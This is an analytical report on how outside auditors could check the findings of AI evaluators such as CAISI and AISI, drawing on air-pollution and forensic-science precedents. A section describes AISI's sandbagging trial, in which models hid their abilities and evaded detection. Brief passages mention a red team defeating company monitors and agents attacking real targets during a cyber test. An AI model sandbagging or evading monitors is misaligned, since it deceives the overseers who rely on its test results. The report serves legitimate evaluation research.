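After the reanalysis, critics in Congress and later at the EPA still attacked the Six Cities study as "secret science", according to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality’s critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*. In January 2021, the EPA issued a rule telling its staff to give more weight to studies whose underlying data were available for independent checking. That month, a federal judge in Montana ruled that the EPA had wrongly treated this as a procedural rule that could take effect immediately. Days later, at the request of the new Biden administration, the judge struck down the rule without deciding whether the policy was good for science.

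President Trump revived the idea in May 2025 with an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. It directs federal agencies to publish the data and models behind influential scientific findings, with exceptions to protect national security, personal information and business secrets. The order applies to the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, so an auditor could cite it when asking CAISI for data. But the national security exception could cover most of CAISI's tests for dangerous capabilities.

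Supporters of open data point out that rules based on these studies cost companies a lot of money, and that those companies should be able to check the evidence. Researchers who control the only copy of the data can also choose sympathetic reviewers. Opponents reply that people give researchers their medical histories trusting a promise of confidentiality. Removing names may not be enough, since someone who knows where and when a person died may be able to identify their record. A rule that discounts confidential data would also set aside some of the best evidence about pollution, even if nobody had found anything wrong with it.

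The reanalysis is good evidence that outsiders can check confidential data thoroughly without publishing it. But it also supports the critics' case, because it happened only after they applied pressure and it uncovered complications that mattered to policy, such as the role of sulfur dioxide.

An AI evaluator could copy most of this arrangement. The main difficulty is time. More than three years passed between Harvard's request and the final report, and the EPA had set its limits long before the report came out. A finding about an AI model can be out of date within months, so the evaluator would need to choose the outside body, clear the reviewers and sign the data agreement before anyone disputed a finding.

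### Open software, cleared reviewers and locked computers

AISI released its testing software, Inspect, in April 2024. Inspect sends tasks to a model, lets it use tools and has another model grade the answers. AISI later added dozens of ready-made tests, and in June 2026 it released more of the software behind its evaluations. Outsiders can use all this to rerun public tests and look for bugs in the code, but they don't get the secret tasks. If everyone uses Inspect, a bug in it could produce the same wrong score in several countries, so at least one team that repeats an important finding should use different software.

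An evaluator could let a few reviewers with security clearance examine the secret tasks. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for a leading AI conference. Researchers would publish whatever they safely could. A confidential panel or approved auditors would examine material too dangerous to publish, and readers would get a summary, the reasons for each omission and a statement of what the reviewers had covered. Researchers who couldn't show their evidence even to these reviewers could mention the result but not use it to argue that a model was safe enough to release. Governments can do this more easily than a conference because they already have ways to clear people for secret work. But, as in the Six Cities case, somebody other than the evaluator should choose the reviewers.

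A third option is to let a computer handle secrets that neither side will show the other. A secure enclave is a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory, so that even the company that owns the machine can't read it. A test would go roughly like this:

1. The evaluator and the developer agree on the program that will run the test and on what it may output.
2. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of its software, and both sides check that it matches what they agreed.
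3. The evaluator sends in the encrypted questions, and the developer sends in the encrypted model.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the approved output, such as an overall score.
5. The enclave shuts down and erases the rest.

In 2024, AISI and Anthropic staff tried this with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for such arrangements. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that agreeing on the program and running it took 28 minutes, with everyone on the same call. The computer needed 71 seconds of that. But nothing secret was involved, because GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's questions. Anthropic could also read AISI's evaluation code, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025).

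*Double Blind Evals* describes the first trial with real secrets, which came out in November 2026. AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, and Singapore's AI safety institute each tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and that Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or responses. The evaluators still had to rely heavily on Google, because it owned the model and the cloud computers, and its services checked the enclave's signature. They also couldn't see some of the model's code, so they couldn't confirm for themselves that it wouldn't leak their prompts.

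CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026. CAISI (2026) said the work would help with evaluations in which data, models or tests must stay confidential, and would inform voluntary standards. The uses it named were measuring AI's effects on workers and productivity. It did not offer to let outsiders recheck its own findings, though OpenMined's software could be used for that too. CAISI could put its transcripts in an enclave, and an auditor could send in a program to recompute the scores.

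An enclave proves which program ran, but not that it ran on the data behind the published finding. The evaluator could publish a digital fingerprint of its test files and transcripts on the same day as the finding, so that anyone who later gets access can confirm that nobody has changed them. An enclave that releases only totals also hides faulty questions and misread answers, so a cleared reviewer should still read a sample of transcripts.

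### When several governments test the same model

In late 2024, American, British and Singaporean evaluators gave the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B the same public tests. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, and SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension, with some questions that have no answer. Each team made its own choices about prompts and settings. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the evaluators' network was then called, published the scores:

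| Team | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1 score, %) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 89.9, later 96.2 | 77.5 |

The teams shared their code and read transcripts together to explain the gap in the maths scores. They traced it to differences in token limits and in how their software picked out the model's answers, and Singapore's score rose by more than six points. On the reading test, the Americans, who asked the model to reason step by step and spent longer improving their instructions, scored more than nine points higher than the British.

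Three teams produced the original maths scores mostly on their own, and their disagreement exposed a problem that none of them had noticed. Their later agreement is weaker evidence because Singapore corrected its score after seeing the others, and teams that look for bugs only when their results stand out tend to end up agreeing. A proficiency test avoids this bias because the organizers already know the right answer.

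These gaps appeared on easy public tests with a model anyone could download. If two evaluators got scores five points apart on a secret test, nobody could conclude much from the difference until the evaluators had compared their set-ups.

In the second exercise, in February 2025, the countries mostly divided the work rather than repeating it. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore tested two models' safeguards in ten languages while other countries helped translate the prompts and graded the answers. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan the Japanese ones, using the same settings but slightly different computing set-ups. These reruns could reveal a problem with Singapore's computing set-up, but not with the prompts or settings that all three countries used.

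The third exercise, published in July 2025, shows how a mistake in a shared test can affect everyone who runs it. AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on two sets of hacking challenges, one of which used code written by CAISI. They first checked that their set-ups matched, and then each changed different settings. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports that one challenge told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Any country that reran the challenge would have reproduced the fault, and people found it only when they examined the transcripts.

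The choice of challenges affected the models' success more than any setting the teams changed. This is a good reason to repeat important findings with new tasks instead of just rerunning the old ones.

In the other half of the exercise, on fraud and data leaks, two AI graders disagreed with human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases. Recomputing the result from the AI graders' scores would repeat the graders' mistakes, so an auditor should have people regrade some of the transcripts.

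The report on the exercise also contradicts itself. In its statistical analysis, raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, hurt Model E but not Model F. Its list of key findings reverses the two models, as does UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a public summary. The mistake was published even though nine participants took part in the exercise. An auditor could find it in an hour by reading the report, without access to any model.

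Two evaluators may call a test "joint" without having checked each other's work. The American and British institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). For Kimi K3, CAISI published one set of results and did not say which institute had run which test, so readers can't tell whether one team or both measured its 32% score on ExploitBench (GLM-5.2 scored 24%). Without separate scores from each institute, an auditor should count the assessment as one measurement.

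In July, AISI said it would also test Kimi K3 on its own hacking tasks and simulated networks once the weights were public. Its list of posts up to late October includes no results from these tests, so an auditor should ask whether AISI ran them and what it found.

The two institutes have come closest to replicating a result with GLM-5.2. They assessed its cyber abilities in separate reports and reached similar conclusions. But they work closely together, and neither has published all its tasks, so outsiders can't tell how much the tests overlapped or whether one team knew the other's result. Next time, each could give its methods and results to a third party before seeing the other's.

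## Testing the evaluator on cases with known answers

Two evaluators can agree and both be wrong, so an auditor needs cases with known answers to find out how often an evaluator is right. The auditor gives the evaluator some models known to have a certain ability and some known to lack it, then counts the misses and false alarms.

### Why most alarms about a rare danger can be false

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that an evaluator flags, and specificity is the share of harmless models that it clears. An auditor needs both numbers, because an evaluator that flagged every model would have a sensitivity of 100% but could not tell dangerous models from harmless ones.

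Suppose an evaluator has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It tests 1,000 models, 20 of which are dangerous, and flags 18 of those 20. It also flags 5% of the 980 harmless models, which is 49. Only 18 of its 67 alarms, or 27%, are correct. The table compares this with a case where half the models are dangerous.

| | 2% of models dangerous | 50% of models dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 18 of 20 | 450 of 500 |
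| Harmless models flagged | 49 of 980 | 25 of 500 |
| Alarms that are right | 27% | 95% |
| All-clears that are wrong | 0.2% | 9.5% |

As AI improves, a larger share of models will have a given dangerous ability. If an evaluator's error rates stay the same, its findings that a model has the ability will then be right more often, and its findings that a model lacks it will be right less often.

### How forensic science came to measure its errors

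Crime laboratories compared fingerprints, hairs and bitemarks for decades before anyone properly measured how often their examiners were wrong. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit once testified that its error rate was one in 11 million, because the FBI had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology pointed out that the witness had wrongly assumed every mistake had come to light. Examiners rarely learn the true answer in real cases. An AI evaluator would make the same error if it inferred its accuracy from a lack of complaints.

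DNA testing provided some of the true answers. In 2002 the FBI used it to recheck hairs that its examiners had matched under a microscope, and found that 11% of the matched pairs came from different people. In 2009 the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the US National Academies, found that prosecutors were using much forensic evidence "without any meaningful scientific validation".

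The Justice Department and the FBI then reviewed what examiners had told juries about hair. NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015), a joint release by the FBI, the Justice Department and two groups that work for defendants, gives the first results. Examiners made erroneous statements in 257 of 268 trials in which their testimony helped the prosecution. Courts sentenced defendants to death in at least 35 of those trials, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of them. One common error was to say or imply that a hair could have come from only one person (Wisconsin Watch, 2017).

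The review judged the examiners' wording, so it doesn't show that 96% of the matches were wrong. An auditor of an AI evaluator should likewise score the test result separately from the claim the evaluator based on it.

In a 2016 report, PCAST examined whether anyone had measured the error rate of each forensic method. For methods that depend on human judgment, it called for "black-box" studies, in which many examiners judge many samples with known answers and researchers count the mistakes. It found enough evidence to support fingerprint comparison and simple DNA analysis, but none for matching bitemarks. In two of the bitemark experiments it reviewed, certified specialists named the wrong biter about one time in six.

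### The FBI's fingerprint study

*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reports the first large black-box study of fingerprint examiners, run by a team that included FBI scientists. The researchers assembled 744 pairs of prints, 520 from the same finger and 224 from different fingers. Each pair combined a print like those left at crime scenes with a cleaner one taken from a known person. To make the non-matching pairs difficult, the researchers searched a database of 58 million people for similar prints. Each of 169 examiners judged about 100 pairs. They could declare a match, rule one out, call the comparison inconclusive, or reject the print as too poor to use.

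The examiners declared six false matches in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, a rate of 0.1%. They wrongly ruled out 7.5% of the true matches, and 85% of the examiners did so at least once. The researchers attribute the difference between the two error rates partly to a professional culture that treats false matches as the more serious mistake. Of the matches that examiners declared, 99.8% were right, but 59% of the pairs they compared were true matches. The 99.8% figure would be lower in work where true matches are rare.

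PCAST left out the inconclusive answers, which raised the false-match rate to 1 in 604, and advised telling juries that it could be as high as 1 in 306. A later study by the Miami-Dade police found a rate of 1 in 24, even though its non-matching pairs should have been easier to tell apart. Of its 42 false matches, 35 looked like clerical errors. PCAST counted them anyway, because researchers should not discard mistakes after seeing the results. Likewise, if an AI evaluator gets a known case wrong because somebody loaded the wrong settings file, the error should count, since the same mistake can happen in a real evaluation.

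Researchers still disagree about how to count inconclusive answers. In a later study of handwriting, examiners made 114 false matches in 3,713 decisions, or 3.1%. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that leaving out the inconclusive answers would raise this to 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that they had counted those answers as neither right nor wrong, and had also published the rate without them.

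Whether inconclusive answers count as errors could matter much more for AI. "We could not rule out that the model helps novices" is an inconclusive answer, and an evaluator that always gave it would have an error rate of zero if such answers didn't count as errors. An auditor should therefore report the error rate both ways, along with the share of findings that were inconclusive.

### Objections to the 2016 report

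The National District Attorneys Association (2016) wrote to President Obama to object to the logic of PCAST's report. The Justice Department complained that PCAST had overlooked "numerous published research studies". PCAST (2017) asked for the studies, and 26 organizations and individuals replied, citing more than 400 papers, most of which PCAST had already reviewed. The Justice Department said in December that it had no studies to add.

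Many forensic organizations argued that experience, training and professional standards could also show that a method works. PCAST replied that these help people apply a sound method but can't show that the method is sound. Hair specialists admitted that nobody knew their error rate, but denied that this made their field less scientific. Mark Perlin, who developed a program for analysing mixed DNA, thought the program's mathematics could not wrongly implicate anyone, so testing was unnecessary. But his program and a rival one had led to different conclusions about the same sample in a murder case.

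Fingerprint specialists objected, with better reason, that black-box studies might use up money for research into more objective methods. PCAST agreed that such research might be the better investment once a method's error rate was known. If nobody had measured it, PCAST thought a field would often do better to stop testifying with that method and develop an objective one instead. AI evaluators could raise the same objection, since a known-answer trial takes staff and computing away from testing real models. They would have a stronger case if they had already published an error rate.

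Some of the opponents' colleagues later did the tests. PCAST had found only one properly designed study of firearms examiners. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) added another, with 173 volunteers, in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*. They estimated false-match rates of 0.656% for bullets and 0.933% for cartridge cases, and found that a few examiners had made most of the errors. An evaluator's average error rate could also hide one weak team. For palm prints, the *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* reports a study with 0.7% false matches and 9.5% false exclusions, an imbalance similar to that in the FBI's work on fingerprints.

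### Proficiency tests and accreditation

A black-box study measures how well a method works across a profession. A proficiency test checks a particular laboratory or examiner, and has to be repeated regularly because staff and equipment change.

Two international standards cover this work. ISO/IEC 17025 is for testing laboratories. An accreditation body inspects the laboratory's equipment, records, staff training and safeguards against bias, and checks that the laboratory has validated its methods. ISO/IEC 17043 is for organizations that run proficiency tests. These organizations must prepare equivalent samples for every laboratory, establish the right answers, and stop participants from sharing results.

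Laboratories usually pay for these tests and choose the providers, who therefore have a reason to make them easy. PCAST quotes the president of the leading American provider as saying, "Easy tests are favored by the community." PCAST recommends that a third party with no stake in the results oversee the tests, and that the provider publish the test problems afterwards so that scientists can judge how hard they were.

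Laboratories also usually know when they are being tested, which changes how people work. Airport security avoids this by hiding weapons in luggage and counting how many the screeners find. The Houston Forensic Science Center slips test samples into its firearms examiners' ordinary work. PCAST wanted large laboratories to do the same within five years, but thought it was too early to require it. The examiners in the FBI study knew they were being tested, and most were volunteers, so the study's error rates may be too low. But the study also left out the second examiner who checks a match in real cases, which could make the rates too high.

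Accreditation shows that a laboratory is well organized and follows its procedures, but not that its method works or how often the laboratory is wrong. As PCAST notes, pseudosciences can have accreditation and codes of ethics too. Published research can mislead in the same way. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* points out that much of the growing literature on fingerprints, such as work on lifting prints and on search algorithms, has little bearing on whether examiners make the right decisions.

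An AI evaluator could still benefit from accreditation, which would force it to keep the records an auditor needs. CAISI would need to get it from outside NIST, which runs its own accreditation programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private AI auditors and assign them to companies, so that companies couldn't pick lenient ones. The same body could prepare known-answer trials for CAISI, as long as CAISI had no say in them.

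### Planting an ability in a model

AI evaluators are easier to test in secret than crime laboratories. Ulery and colleagues thought it might be impractical to slip test cases into work with physical evidence, but possible where the work was fully electronic. AI evaluation is fully electronic, and every copy of a model is identical. A trial could go like this:

1. The auditor takes an open-weight model and trains some copies in a narrow skill that stands in for a dangerous one, such as breaking into an invented program. Other copies get the same amount of training in something unrelated.
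2. A separate team confirms which copies have the skill.
3. The evaluator receives the copies under code names, mixed in with its ordinary work. Nobody tells it how many have the skill.
4. The evaluator writes its findings in its usual wording, and the auditor compares them with the truth.

The auditor should hide the number of trained copies from the evaluator. In some firearms studies, examiners knew that the right gun was always among the choices, so they only had to pick the closest match. PCAST found that such studies understated error rates by more than a hundredfold.

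The main drawback is that testing enough planted models takes a long time. An evaluator that makes no mistakes on 10 planted models could still have an error rate as high as 26%, and testing 30 would only lower that limit to about 10%. AISI's standard tests take one to two weeks per model, so 30 models would occupy one team for most of a year. A sensible auditor would put a few planted models through the whole process and test individual parts of it, such as grading, on hundreds of cases that are quick to run.

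To test human or AI graders, specialists first agree on the right marks for a set of answers, including some that are fluent but wrong and some that are clumsy but right. The auditor then mixes these answers into the ordinary marking. This is better than just comparing AI graders with human ones, as AISI and its partners did in their 2025 exercise on fraud and data leaks, because the human may be wrong when the two disagree. AISI has also published a statistical framework for assessing how reliable AI graders are.

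Graders may also be swayed by what they know about a case. In a small 2006 experiment, five fingerprint examiners re-examined pairs of prints they had matched years earlier. The researchers told them these were the prints from a notorious FBI mistake, and four of the five no longer declared a match. CAISI often compares Chinese models with American ones, so an auditor could give its graders the same answers twice, with the developers' names swapped, and see whether the marks change.

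### Submitting the same model twice

The auditor can also test the evaluator without knowing the right answer by submitting one model under two code names a few months apart. If the evaluator's methods haven't changed, its two findings should match.

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 of the original examiners after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their matches and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the changed answers became inconclusive. The retest included four of the false matches from the first study, and the examiners who had made them did not repeat any, so those mistakes were probably lapses that a second look can catch.

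A second examiner helps less if both find the same cases hard. In the 2011 study, two examiners would both have wrongly ruled out the same true match about 0.3% of the time if their mistakes had been independent. The researchers estimated the real figure at 0.85%. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply AISI's error rate by CAISI's to estimate how often both would be wrong about a model, especially since they use similar methods.

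Resubmission is hardest with closed models because the developer has to cooperate and the evaluator's staff may recognize the model by its style or by its name in the outputs. The auditor can run an open-weight model on its own servers and remove the obvious clues to its identity.

### AISI's trial with underperforming models

AISI has published one trial of this general kind, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether evaluators can tell when a model is hiding its ability (sandbagging). One team prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tests than they could have. The other team had to identify those two without knowing how the first team had made them. A referee enforced the rules.

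In a practice round with simpler models, the detection methods mostly worked, though the team missed one sandbagging model. The team then spent 160 person-hours on the harder set and judged only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly accusing all three honest ones. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it found the sandbagging model it had missed but still got only two of the five right.

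In the first phase, the team's sensitivity was therefore one out of two and its specificity zero out of three. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are too small to give a useful error rate. A team that correctly cleared honest models 63% of the time would still wrongly accuse all three in about one trial in twenty. The difference between the practice round and the real one is more informative, because it shows how much an easy trial can overstate a team's accuracy.

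The trial also showed that training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. Some honest models improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. An evaluator that only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need that proof, because it can test the model after training. But AISI often can't train the closed models it tests, which include the most capable ones.

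AISI deserves credit for publishing a defeat, but it and its partners ran the trial themselves, and both sandbagging models were versions of the same open-weight model. A model that learned to hide its ability without anyone intending it might be easier or harder to catch. The trial also didn't measure how often AISI's routine tests for dangerous abilities are wrong, and no trial that did appears in AISI's list of posts up to late October 2026. AISI has experience running such trials on others, since its red team tries to defeat the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own models.

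### Scoring old findings against later events

Events after a model's release can also show whether a finding was right. The auditor lists the evaluator's past findings with their exact wording and dates, and decides what would count against each one before looking for evidence. Otherwise the auditor could too easily explain away an awkward result.

Independent tests are the clearest evidence of whether an evaluator's estimates are accurate. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the American frontier. AISI later estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The two estimates for DeepSeek don't strictly conflict, because CAISI's covered five domains. But cyber was one of DeepSeek's weaker domains in CAISI's tests, so AISI's shorter gap is some evidence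 that eight months was too long.

Incidents are harder to interpret:

| The evaluator said | An attacker later succeeded with the model | No known attack |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do it | The finding was probably right | The finding was wrong, safeguards worked, nobody tried, or nobody noticed |
| The model cannot do it | The evaluator missed it, or better tools came later | The finding was right, nobody tried, or nobody noticed |

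Safeguards can make a correct warning look like a false alarm. If an evaluator warns that a model is dangerous, the developer may add filters or release it only to selected companies, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. There may then be no attacks because the warning led to these precautions. After an all-clear, the developer releases the model widely and many people probe it, so any mistake by the evaluator is more likely to come to light. Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias, which occurs when a test's result affects which patients get the follow-up that would show whether the result was right.

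Even when an attack happens, investigators may not know which model the attacker used, or whether the attack would have worked without it. Developers could help by giving the auditor their records of banned accounts and blocked requests.

Open-weight models are the best models to score, because developers can't restrict access to them after release or force users to keep filters on. CAISI and AISI reported that Kimi K3 never ran arbitrary code in ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The benchmark is public, so anyone with the model's weights can try to do better. If someone succeeds with the same tools and token limit, the evaluators were unlucky or made a mistake. If success takes much better tools, their result was accurate for their set-up but underestimated what an attacker could achieve.

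The auditor also has to judge each finding only on the models and situations it covered. In April 2026, AISI reported that four models had not sabotaged safety research in its simulations. Three months later, agents running on newer models attacked real targets during one of AISI's cyber tests. The attacks don't show that the April finding was wrong, because the models and the situation were different. But an evaluator can protect its record by saying very little, so the auditor should also count how many of its findings were specific enough for later events to prove them wrong.

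## Judging what is published and what is withheld

An auditor can score an evaluator's old findings only if the evaluator published them in enough detail. A report can leave out how the test worked, and a series of accurate reports can still mislead by leaving out whole models.

### The least a report should contain

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria, which together mean that a reader needs to know:

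- who might attack, how, and which of the model's abilities would help them
- which scores would show that the model has the ability or lacks it, and whether the evaluator decided this in advance
- a sample question and answer, with dangerous details blacked out
- how many questions there were, what form the answers took, and who wrote and checked the scoring guide
- who or what graded the answers, and how well the graders agreed
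- the exact version of the model, its safeguards, and the prompts, tools and limits
- the scores, margins of error, number of runs, and results under other conditions
- how human experts did on the test, or why the comparison would make no sense
- the conclusion, the evidence behind it, what would have changed it, and any disagreement about it

STREAM also calls for a forecast of how the model's performance might improve and a statement of how long staff had to consider the results before release.

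Small omissions from a model report can hide important differences between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. On a virology test in which the model picked one answer to each question, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. The test's makers later had both models pick every correct answer, which is harder, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Readers who saw only the first result could easily have thought that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

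Each STREAM criterion earns one point, half a point or nothing. An evaluator can leave out sensitive details without losing points if it shows them to an independent party, who vouches for them in the report. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny if it falls short on any criterion. But STREAM grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test could get full marks if the evaluator described it fully.

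Reed and colleagues applied the standard to reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind from spring 2025. None of the three included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a statement of which results would have refuted its conclusion. Security is a weak reason to omit the sample question. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published by the AI companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, recommends including one with details such as the name of the virus removed.

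### Scoring CAISI's biology test

CAISI's July 2026 report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 includes a private test of whether models answer sensitive biology questions. The test measures willingness to help, not ability, so STREAM fits it only loosely. Seven of STREAM's 28 criteria don't apply, because the test had no human graders or human comparison group and the model was already public. The table gives scores for the other 21.

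| STREAM asks for | What CAISI published | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Threat and ability | The subject, but no type of attacker or path to harm | 0 |
| What a score would show | The test covers compliance and detail, not accuracy | 0.5 |
| Sample question and answer | Nothing | 0 |
| Number of questions | Nothing | 0 |
| Answer format and scoring | Share of "fully compliant" answers, and share of relevant keywords in each | 0.5 |
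| Authors and checking of the scoring guide | Only that CAISI created the test | 0 |
| Name of the grading model | Nothing | 0 |
| Grading process | A keyword rubric for each question | 0.5 |
| Whether anyone checked the grader | Nothing | 0 |
| Model version | The FP8 version of the public weights | 1 |
| Safeguards and attempts to get round them | The safeguards, but not how many jailbreaks it tried | 0.5 |
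| Elicitation | General settings, but no prompts or tools | 0 |
| Main scores | Charts, without reasons for the choice of measures | 0.5 |
| Margin of error and number of runs | Neither stated | 0 |
| Results under other conditions | With and without a jailbreak | 1 |
| Reason for having no human comparison | Nothing | 0 |
| Another comparison | American and other Chinese models | 0.5 |
| Conclusion about ability and risk | About safeguards only | 0 |
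| What would have changed the conclusion | Nothing | 0 |
| Forecast | Nothing | 0 |
| Disagreements | Nothing | 0 |

The total is 5 out of 21. Some of these scores are debatable, so an auditor should have two people score independently and then settle their differences, as Reed and colleagues did for most tests. CAISI earned at least half a point on 8 of 21 criteria. The best-documented test in OpenAI's report did so on 11 of 20, and the best in Google DeepMind's did so on 5 of 19. CAISI therefore reported this test about as well as companies were reporting theirs a year earlier.

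A low score means that outsiders can't tell whether CAISI's finding is right or wrong. CAISI could have earned four more points by stating the number of questions, naming the grading model, reporting the results of a check on that model, and giving the margin of error with the number of runs. None of these details would help anyone make a weapon. For its cyber tests, the same report gives the number of tasks, the limits on each run and standard errors, so readers have more reason to trust those results.

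### What happened in Washington in 2026

On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. By 11 May, the announcement was gone. Its web address first showed an error message and later redirected to CAISI's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to these models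 for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order says it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing.

NIST is only one of several bodies the three agencies must consult. The agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't provide for publishing them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic didn't provide for public transparency either.

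On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story, which relied on unnamed sources. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

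The Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and the White House science director on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that publishing findings helps American researchers and warns businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. In August, other members of Congress asked about the halt.

The non-profit Protect Democracy filed a freedom-of-information request about the rules of the new testing framework on 7 August. It sued at the start of September, complaining of a "secret de facto regulatory regime", as quoted in Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

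Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the terms on which companies join a related clearinghouse, the names of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for these arrangements. On 30 October, the government sent a letter refusing to release any of the 30 records it had found, which came to 60 pages (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, 2026). It refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

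The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it under three exemptions, which cover classified information, information that other laws protect, and internal deliberations. The third looks weak if the document is final, because American courts don't let agencies treat their final policies as deliberations. But the government needs only one valid exemption to withhold the document. If Protect Democracy wins, it will get the framework's rules but not CAISI's test results.

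### The case for secrecy

A detailed report on an unreleased model could tell attackers which model to steal, or which kinds of attack to try once it comes out. Withholding the report gives companies time to patch their software first. If developers knew the exact threshold for a covered model, they could tune a model to score just below it. Companies might also refuse to hand over unreleased models if they feared the government would publish what it learned. Gizmodo reports that the June instruction came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Budd, who wanted CAISI to publish, accepted that foreign theft and sabotage were real risks.

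These are good reasons to withhold test questions, working attacks and, for a while, results on unreleased models, but weaker reasons to withhold everything. AISI's reports on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 gave success rates without revealing the attacks. Secrecy also makes a wrong standard error or a faulty task much less likely to be found, because only the people who made it can see it.

The security argument also fits poorly with what CAISI later published. In July it reported that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, will help build software exploits. Attackers can use that information immediately, and nobody can recall the model. CAISI could reply that businesses need to know this before they adopt the model, and that delaying the report wouldn't make the model safer. That is reasonable, but American businesses need similar warnings about American models.

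### Which models CAISI reported on

The news that CAISI had stopped publishing seems to conflict with NIST's website, which lists several later assessments. CAISI reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026, and on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. An assessment of GLM-5.3, which came out on 14 August, followed. All four models are Chinese.

CAISI (2026) completed the GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July. The text gives a stock market value from 17 July, so someone must have edited it after the assessment was completed, perhaps during clearance.

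NIST's list includes no 2026 report devoted to an American model, though the list may be incomplete. The pattern began before the June instruction. Since CAISI took that name in June 2025, its reports on individual models have covered models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, all Chinese companies. Under its earlier name, it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its British partner in 2024.

Both accounts can therefore be true. Either the pause never covered Chinese models, or it ended for them within weeks. An auditor could find out which by asking for the instruction, with its date and exact scope.

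American models appear in these reports only for comparison. The GLM-5.2 report shows that Mythos Preview is much better at building exploits, but CAISI left it out of the safeguard tests and drew no separate conclusion about its danger. In the Kimi K3 report, CAISI mostly didn't name the American models. It reported that the two most capable ones completed the simulated company network in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, but didn't identify them.

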